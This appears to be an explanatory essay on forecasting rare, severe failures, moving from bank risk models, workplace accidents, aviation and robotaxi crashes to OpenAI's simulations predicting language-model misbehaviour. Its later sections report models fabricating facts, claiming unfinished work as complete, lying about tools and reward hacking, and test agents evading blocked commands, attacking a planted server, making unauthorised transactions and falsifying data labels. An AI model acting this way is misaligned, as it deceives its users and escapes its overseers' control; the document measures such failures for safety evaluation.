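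Extreme value statisticians agree that past averages are a poor guide, but think that the tail itself can be modelled if the process behind it is stable. McNeil and Frey published a well-known method for financial returns in 2000, which works in two steps. The first is a *GARCH model*, which forecasts how volatile tomorrow will be from how volatile today was. If σ² is the variance and ε is the part of the day's return that the model did not predict, then

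σ²(tomorrow) = *b*₀ + *b*₁σ²(today) + *b*₂ε²(today)

Dividing each past ε by that day's σ puts calm and turbulent days on the same scale. The second step is to fit a curve to the largest of these rescaled losses. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the chance that a loss above a high threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is approximately (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ). Here β sets the scale, and for heavy tails ξ is one divided by the tail index. Multiplying the result by tomorrow's forecast volatility gives tomorrow's risk. The method can therefore still work after a sudden rise in volatility, as long as the *b* values and the shape of the tail stay the same.

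O'Brien and Szerszen tested this approach on the same banks. During the crisis, a simple GARCH model without the second step still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' own measures, and its exceptions no longer clustered. When they added the second step to estimate expected shortfall, the estimates were reasonably close before the crisis but imprecise and too low during it. So modelling the changes in volatility helped a good deal in predicting how often large losses would occur, but less in predicting how large they would be.

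In practice, Cirillo and Taleb are closer to the extreme value statisticians than their attack on averages may suggest, because they too rely on the tail index, which they consider less noisy than the observed average. But even a small error in the index can produce a large error in the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 losses follow a Pareto distribution exactly and the estimated index is 1.1. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 1.03 to 1.17, which corresponds to an expected loss between 32 and 7 times the minimum loss. Usually only the largest losses fit the Pareto form. With 100 of those and the same estimate, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.32, and the expected loss is infinite for any index of 1 or less. A good extreme value analysis will at least report this uncertainty, which a simple average does not show.

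### Too few losses or a changed process

A forecast of extreme losses can fail because the record is too short or because the process that produces the losses has changed. More data of the same kind will eventually correct the forecast if the only problem is a short record, but old data can make it worse if the process has changed.

The crisis was mostly the second kind of failure, at least judging by the number of exceptions. Losses exceed value at risk at the 99% level on about one day in 100, so a bank with 750 days of data has seven or eight such losses. If days were independent and nothing had changed, sampling error would usually leave the true exception rate between 0.4% and 1.9%. The rates from June 2007 were 2.7% to 10%. The exceptions also came in clusters, which a short record from a stable process would not by itself produce.

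O'Brien and Szerszen also ran historical simulations on each bank's past trading results. A one-year window gave slightly more accurate exception rates than a two-year window because the older data was less relevant. But exceptions still clustered with the shorter window.

Berkowitz and O'Brien had already found the same pattern at six large US banks in 2002. The banks' value-at-risk estimates were generally too cautious, but losses exceeded them in clusters after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

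The two failures are harder to tell apart for the largest losses. When a bank loses several billion dollars for the first time, it may have had only a short record of a heavy-tailed process, the risks of its mortgage securities may have changed, or both, and the loss alone is not enough to determine which.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) compares large-scale harms from AI with the 2008 crisis. Kolt takes the term *black swan* from Taleb, who uses it for an event that has an extreme impact, that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, and that people find easy to explain afterwards. The Pareto losses above 1,000 would not be black swans, because anyone who had correctly fitted a distribution to the smaller losses would expect them.

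Kolt expects such events from AI mostly because the technology is changing. Larger models and datasets have produced new abilities without warning, and he thinks harms can arrive in the same way. He also thinks the risk comes from how AI systems interact with the organisations and rules around them, so even a long record of the model alone would be incomplete. His examples, such as automated farming systems that cause large crop failures, are possibilities rather than recorded losses, and they cannot show how likely a black swan is. But Kolt also argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that are hard to quantify, and the banks' experience supports him, since their measured risk was low and their records were nearly clean before June 2007.

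A closer parallel is between historical simulation and deployment simulation. A bank applies its current positions to past market moves, much as a developer runs its new model on past conversations. Each can measure the effect of its own changes, but not the effect of conditions missing from the record.

At the three banks with fewer exceptions in the crisis, forecasts based on current positions predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss better than a simulation from past trading results alone. But there were still too many exceptions when the market changed. AI developers can probably expect something similar, with good forecasts while use stays roughly the same and poor ones when users or attackers start doing something new.

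AI developers can run a model on invented inputs as often as they like and observe what it does, whereas a bank that simulates a market crash has to guess how other traders would react. Developers can therefore apply extreme value theory to a model's risk per input, as Jones and colleagues do, without waiting for real losses.

Applying it to AI harm is much harder because such harm has no agreed unit. A bank can express every trading loss in dollars by the end of the day. A developer has no obvious way to measure a deleted database, a leaked medical record and bad advice to a suicidal user on one scale, and some of the harm may take months to appear.

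The measured distribution of error severity, including whether it has a heavy tail, depends partly on what raters mean by their scores. If they score severity from 1 to 5, the highest score is only five times the lowest. But if each step stands for ten times as much harm, a 5 is 10,000 times as bad as a 1, and a few 5s can outweigh all the other errors combined.

AI systems also lack a long series of recorded losses. O'Brien and Szerszen had several years of daily results from each bank, including days when nothing went wrong. AI incident reports rarely include runs without incidents, and a rise or fall in reported incidents may reflect how many people were looking for them, much as with the Chinese tax collectors.

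A developer can, however, limit the harm from a single failure. Capping each loss in the Pareto example at 1,000 lowers the expected loss from 11 to about 6, even though failures are as frequent as before. The cap also makes past losses more informative, because the average no longer depends on events that a record of ordinary length will probably miss. Backups stored where the agent couldn't reach them would have capped the loss at PocketOS.

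## Small failures and severe accidents in industry, aviation and self-driving cars

AI has no long record of both small and severe failures, but factories, mines and airlines do, and one is growing for self-driving cars. Researchers can use such records to check whether the places or periods with more small failures also had more severe ones.

### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small failures predict severe accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931, after work with about 1,500 organisations, that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle. If it held everywhere, a firm could estimate its risk of a death by counting small accidents, which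 are more common, and reduce that risk by preventing them.

The ratio is hard to check. The safety consultant Fred Manuele later looked for Heinrich's original records and could not find them. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) finds a similar pyramid in the accident statistics of most countries, but this is weak support for the ratio, because any set of accidents forms a pyramid if the severe ones are rarer than the mild ones.

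Suppose a firm has 3,000 slips a year, one of which causes a major injury, and 90 falls from height, nine of which cause major injuries. It has 309 accidents for every major injury, which is close to Heinrich's ratio. If the firm halves the number of slips, its accidents drop by 49%, but its major injuries drop only from 10 to 9.5.

ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* reports that total workplace injuries in the United States declined steadily while the number of deaths rose between 2003 and 2006 and the death rate stayed the same. Three years is short, and employers may also have reported a smaller share of minor injuries. But the figures fit safety writer Dan Petersen's view that severe injuries come from different circumstances than minor ones.

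*Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* tested Petersen's view against Heinrich's using investigations of 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in type and in contributing factors, which supports Petersen's view. Twenty fatal accidents is a small sample, but all 99 accidents were serious, and fatal accidents probably differ more from trivial accidents than from other serious ones.

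The best evidence for Heinrich's claim comes from mines. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes a study he led, which found that less severe events in a mine help predict a later death there. This is compatible with the national figures. A badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind, so small accidents can be a sign of bad management. But the ratio of small accidents to deaths may still differ between mines, and preventing the small accidents may not prevent the deaths.

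Practitioners still disagree about Heinrich's views. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the consultant Michael Taubitz says these views constrain people trying to prevent rare, severe incidents, while the safety trainer Bob LoMastro thinks critics take Heinrich too literally.

### Airlines with more incidents had fewer deaths

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compares each major US airline's rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures with its passengers' risk of death. The comparison covers airlines with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, from January 1990 to March 1996.

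Death risk is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. Death risk is the sum of these values divided by the number of flights, so it reflects the severity of crashes as well as their frequency.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
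|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so carriers with more non-fatal events had somewhat lower death risk. Barnett and Wang conclude that data on such events do not help measure an airline's current safety, though safety staff should still learn what they can from each event.

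The negative correlation may be due to chance. The United States had only about ten carriers of this size, and a correlation across ten carriers must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation could also be negative because careful airlines report more incidents, but that should affect minor incidents most, since they are the easiest to leave out, and the correlation was strongest for serious accidents.

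The larger problem is that an airline's recorded death risk is mostly luck. A carrier that averages one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade. Between 1987 and 1996, USAir's death risk was about five times that of the other large carriers with national networks. Barnett and Wang calculate that if all these carriers had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance of one doing as badly as USAir. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'. A measure this noisy will correlate only weakly even with an incident rate that tracks the true risk perfectly. The study therefore doesn't support using incident rates to forecast deaths, but it can't show that they are useless.

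A comparison over time also suggests that incident rates are a poor predictor of deaths. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that the major US airlines reported twice as many incidents and accidents per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while their passengers' risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. Better reporting may explain some of the rise in incidents, but a forecaster who had only the reported rate would have expected more deaths.

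The risk of dying on a flight seems to have depended more on the route than on the airline. From 1987 to 1996, the death risk on domestic jet flights was about 1 in 8 million in rich democracies and 1 in 500,000 in developing countries. On flights between the two groups of countries, it was about 1 in 600,000 for airlines from either group. Judging the rich countries' airlines by their domestic record would have underestimated their risk on these routes by a factor of about 13. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by assuming that an agent's failure rate with one set of inputs and permissions applies to another.

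### Near misses before Challenger and Three Mile Island

The airline study counted very different events together. A near miss is more informative if engineers know what would have turned it into an accident.

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through an O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission investigating the accident, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

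The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss were too few to settle the disagreement. By the method behind the rule of three, they give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the loss rate per flight. The record of older rockets was more helpful. A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. When the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The failure rate of older, quite different rockets was thus a far better guide than the managers' confidence in the shuttle.

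Several shuttle flights before Challenger's last had also come back with damaged O-ring seals, and managers took the safe returns as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley related the damage on 23 earlier flights to the temperature at launch. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off, compared with about 2% at 60°F. They already knew which part had failed, and they had to extrapolate because no earlier launch had been colder than 53°F. Still, the near misses contained information about the risk of an accident that a count of successful flights would have left out.

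The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used near misses in this way since 1979, in its *Accident Sequence Precursor* programme. When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts calculate the probability that the event would have damaged the reactor core, given the safety equipment still working. Suppose a plant loses outside power and has two backup generators, each with an independent 1-in-50 chance of failing to start. The chance of losing all power is then 1 in 2,500. If ten such events occur in 1,000 reactor-years, the estimated rate of total power loss from this cause is 4 in a million per reactor-year, even if no plant has ever lost all power.

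People who argue for studying small failures usually cite Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

Precursor analysis avoids Heinrich's main mistake by weighting each near miss according to how close it came to disaster. But the weights come from a model of the plant. If the two generators share a fuel tank, their failures are not independent and 1 in 2,500 is too low. The estimate also excludes the risk from any route to disaster that is missing from the model.

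Weights are also hard to derive from accident records alone. Between 1994 and 2007, US airports had 199 runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly on a runway) in the most serious category and 1,449 in the next two. Three incursions were fatal, which is one for every 66 incursions in the top category or one for every 550 in all three. Three fatal accidents are too few to show how the risk divides between the categories.

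An AI developer could treat blocked actions as precursors. If an agent tries to delete a live database but lacks the credentials, a precursor analyst would ask how likely the agent was to have had them.

### How many miles without a death?

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any AI system that can kill people. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

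Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes many more miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Paddock worked, estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. In that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer about 44. The difference of 11 is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass such a test only about half the time. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND and two companies used a bell curve in such calculations, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

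Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before release, since existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to gather it. As a result, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), nobody may be able to measure the cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the roads.

Self-driving fleets have driven far more miles since then. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, up from the 220.6 million it had reported three months earlier. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 5 billion would still take about 25 years.

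### Waymo's crashes by severity

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved. The table gives rates per million miles up to June 2026. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences, and the 95% intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

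| Outcome | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The data have a known gap because Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and classifies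 a crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain one. With only three serious crashes on record, a few missing reports could noticeably change the results.

The table also allows a test of Heinrich's idea. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, whereas Waymo has about 61. At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. Waymo had three, and the chance of seeing three or fewer at that ratio is under 1%. The human figure for all injury crashes is corrected for unreported crashes and the figure for serious ones is not, but correcting both would lower the human ratio and widen the gap. So the ratio of small to severe failures changed when software replaced the human driver. In this case severe crashes became a smaller share of the total, so a forecast based on minor crashes and the human ratio would have been too pessimistic.

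The mix of crashes also changed. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A single crash rate does not show this difference. If rear-end crashes tend to be milder, this difference may explain part of the higher ratio.

Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars are no worse than average. With one death, supporting the same claim would take about 430 million miles. Waymo also cites a different kind of evidence, simulations of past fatal crashes.

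### A crash that the average did not foreshadow

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also had a good record before its worst accident. In April 2023, it said that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. By autumn, they had driven about 5 million miles.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the accident as the most severe in Cruise's history.

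The engineering firm Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software then failed to detect where the pedestrian was, and it misjudged the car's position and which part of the car had hit her, as CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports. Cruise explains that the software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled forward instead of making an emergency stop.

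Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a light knock from the side. Earlier minor collisions could have triggered the same behaviour many times without harming anyone, and it would have appeared in crash records as normal driving. The behaviour became dangerous only when a person was under the car. Testing that exact situation would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, while more ordinary driving would mostly have added harmless cases.

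When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of such a crash in a fleet's first 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without learning of the fault.

Even afterwards, the crash would barely have shown in Cruise's average crash rate. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, or about two in 5 million. A company with one such crash in 5 million miles would still have a lower rate than human drivers. But few people would judge a car that drags a pedestrian by its average crash rate. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging.

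The first public account of the accident left out the dragging, which was the software's fault. That omission matters, whatever its cause, to anyone who relies on company records. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise meant to show officials the dragging in a video, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed the dragging out. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the investigation blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment rather than deliberate deception.

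### When the software changes while the miles add up

A record of small failures is most useful for predicting severe ones when the same fault causes both and the system stays the same while the record grows. The damaged O-rings met the first condition, and a mine under the same management probably comes close to meeting both. The second condition is hard to meet with self-driving cars because developers keep updating the software.

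Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It says that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part for statistical analysis, and that researchers have long combined different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic braking. The combined record is a fair measure of what the fleet has done so far. Waymo separately assesses whether a new release is safe before releasing it, using tests and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

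The three months to June 2026 show how little the crash record can add to that argument. The fleet drove about 51 million miles with no new serious crashes recorded, leaving the total at three. Human drivers would have had about eight over the same distance. At the earlier rate, 0.7 crashes would be expected in the quarter, so a count of zero fits that rate well. But by the rule of three, zero crashes is also compatible with a rate more than four times as high. If an update in April had tripled the risk of a serious crash, these figures would probably not have shown it.

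Waymo's record over several years is more reassuring. Its reported reduction in serious crashes was 85% at 57 million miles, 92% at about 170 million and 95% at 271 million. Each figure includes the miles in the earlier ones, so they are not independent, but a large and lasting deterioration would have shown up. The severe crash rate has therefore stayed low through many updates, on similar kinds of roads and with tests before each release. This is decent evidence that the next release will have a similar rate of the kinds of crash already on record.

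Waymo's safety record is much weaker evidence about a new fault like Cruise's. If an update introduced a fault that caused one severe crash per 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have to drive for about 18 months at its 2026 pace to have a 95% chance of at least one such crash. The company would probably have replaced the software by then.

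## How well one release's failure rates forecast the next

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, so its record can't show how well one release's crash rate forecasts the next one's. Williams and colleagues compared language model releases directly, looking for the same 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

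In GPT-5.4's conversations, the failure rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers. These failures were frequent enough to count, so the researchers could check their forecasts. This makes the study good evidence on whether failure rates carry over from one release to the next. But few of these failures would do as much harm as the PocketOS deletion, so the study is only indirect evidence about severe failures.

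### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model answer that message, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
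4. Write a grader for each kind, in this case an instruction to another language model, and freeze it. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides their mistakes. If they catch only half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the observed rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. The method also replaces only one answer per conversation, so it misses anything that builds up over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations early on and found no meaningful improvement.

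For GPT-5.4, they *preregistered* the test, recording their forecasts and scoring rule before looking at the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have adjusted these to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to help a developer decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are entirely retrospective.

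### The forecast that nothing changes

The previous-rate baseline for GPT-5.4 is GPT-5.2's rate in each category. The table compares this baseline with the simulation for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (previous-rate forecast) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4's observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
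| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test whether the simulation had a real advantage, Williams and colleagues flipped the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination, about a million. In about 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well against the baseline as it did in the real results (p = 0.66). The study therefore does not support the claim that simulation beats the baseline overall.

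In the April registration, the researchers entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With this error, the simulation had a better average score than the baseline, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Correcting the error put the baseline ahead.

Based on the published rates, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 for both the baseline and the simulation. The largest errors were a factor of about five for the baseline, on extremist content, and a factor of 21 for the simulation, on calculator hacking.

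The baseline does well because its error equals the change in the rate, and many rates barely changed. In nine of the 20 categories, the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the baseline was close to right. The simulation, which has errors of its own, came closer in only three of those nine. It came closer in eight of the other 11. If the two methods were equally likely to come closer in each category, the simulation would do at least this well about one time in nine, so this result alone is weak evidence that simulation is better when rates change.

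But the baseline gives the same forecast whatever the new model does, so it cannot predict a change. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase the simulation forecast almost exactly. A developer who relied on GPT-5.2's record would have been right about concealed uncertainty and badly wrong about tools, and could not have told from the record which forecast was wrong. When deciding whether to release a model, a warning of such an increase may matter more than slightly better accuracy on average.

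The average also gives little weight to rare failures. If *K* of *N* answers misbehave and the forecast rate is *p*, the score for a category is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores best when it equals the observed rate. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the baseline's forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of five. The error on fabricated facts raises the score about 27 times as much, because fabricated facts are about 70 times as common. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about every very rare failure with little effect on the score.

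Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates over 60 forecasts, one per category for each of three releases. But the categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than 100, so any forecast that predicts far more fabricated facts than extremist content will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline.

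The failure rate also changes during a release. In the typical category, the weekly rate varied more within a release than between releases, although in the most variable categories the differences between releases were larger. Some of the variation within a release may occur because OpenAI changes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and other settings without replacing the model. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations for a simulation. Recent data is probably better for the baseline too, since a three-month average can differ from the rate at the end of that period.

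### Hard prompts and clean scores

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes for each model, report results on *Challenging Prompts*, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine of the 20 categories have such a test, so test results for three releases can be compared with how the models behaved in use.

In 13 cases, the failure rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), while the hard prompts did so in seven (54%), about what chance would give. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of such changes.

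Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer on that test, so the score stayed the same at every release. In use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 conversations, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. The early figures are shaky, since 2.0 per 100,000 is only about four conversations in a sample of 200,000, but the last is based on about 32 conversations.

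Non-violent crime is an even clearer example of a misleading zero score. GPT-5.2 had given unsafe answers to 7.7% of those hard prompts, and GPT-5.4 gave none. Williams and colleagues forecast the rate in use for each category by fitting a line to the logarithms of earlier models' test results and rates in use. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 on non-violent crime was 0.7 cases per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, about 16 times higher and not much below GPT-5.2's 13.2.

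The simulation's forecasts of failure rates were more accurate than the hard-prompt forecasts in six of the nine categories, and its average score across all nine was better (p = 0.047). But the researchers don't treat this result as confirmed, because they found and corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, GPT-5.1 would do arithmetic in the browser tool and present it as a search. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

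In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the model's release. This is the study's only example of the audit finding a new failure mode, and it was an easy one because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

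Even with the behaviour on the list, the simulation badly underestimated its rate. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate. The observed rate was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's, so assuming no change would have given a more accurate forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own conversations and compared the resulting failure rate with its real one. The model and conversations were the same, so apart from sampling noise, any gap must come from differences between the simulated environment and the live product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors, including this one. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's, which isolates the effect of changes in what users ask. If the simulated environment had matched the live product perfectly, the largest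 remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers suspect that the main fault was technical, since they had generated the simulated answers with different software from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. The fix is encouraging, but the error suggests that even a small difference in conditions can matter more than the choice of conversations. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in a later simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the earlier forecast for this category was off by a factor of 21, so a cautious reader would wait for the rate in actual use.

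### Forecasting what agents will do

Chats are easier to replay than agent runs. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

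A test of this used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. A language model acting as judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of each run and had to pick the real one. When the simulation was made without these aids, the judge wrongly picked it 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

OpenAI has since published such forecasts alongside new models, though outsiders cannot check them well. When it released GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Those forecasts therefore lacked one of the method's main advantages, which is that a forecast can be checked afterwards.

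The GPT-5.6 system card also forecast severe misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI's monitor scores the severity of each flagged action from 0 to 4, where 3 means something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation predicted more severity-3 actions than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored its own employees' use. This is one of the few published forecasts of serious failures that came true. But some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the previous model's use.

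The rate of severe flags instead fell with the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each completed the same 54,218 Codex tasks. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, and Astra received 34. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Flags at severity 1 or 2 also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but flags for searching for credentials rose. Using the previous model's rate as the forecast would therefore have given too low a rate for Sol and, if actual use matched the simulation, about twice the actual rate for Astra.

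Neither model received a severity-4 flag. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of severity-4 actions, provided that the monitor would have recognised them.

### The same tests, one release apart

Astra's system card also gives results for both models on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. These results differed much more between the two models than the rates in simulated use did.

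| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Agent works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Agent attacks a planted server outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Agent makes unauthorised transactions in office tasks | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Agent takes destructive actions in office tasks | 2.9% | 0% |
| Agent falsifies data labels in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |
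| At least one of 15 hidden instructions succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Part of the difference may come from how testers choose their tasks. OpenAI warns that older models look worse on its jailbreak tests because the prompts were meant to break them. OpenAI built the planted-server test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and used only the hardest tasks from an existing set. A test designed around one model's weaknesses will tend to make the next model look better, even if the next model has different weaknesses.

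The size of an improvement between models also does not carry over from one set of instructions to another. The office results come from agents without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to ask the user first. Without the policy, the two models' rates of unauthorised transactions differ by a factor of 5.6. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate fell only from 7.4% in the older model to 4.3% in the newer one, a factor of 1.7.

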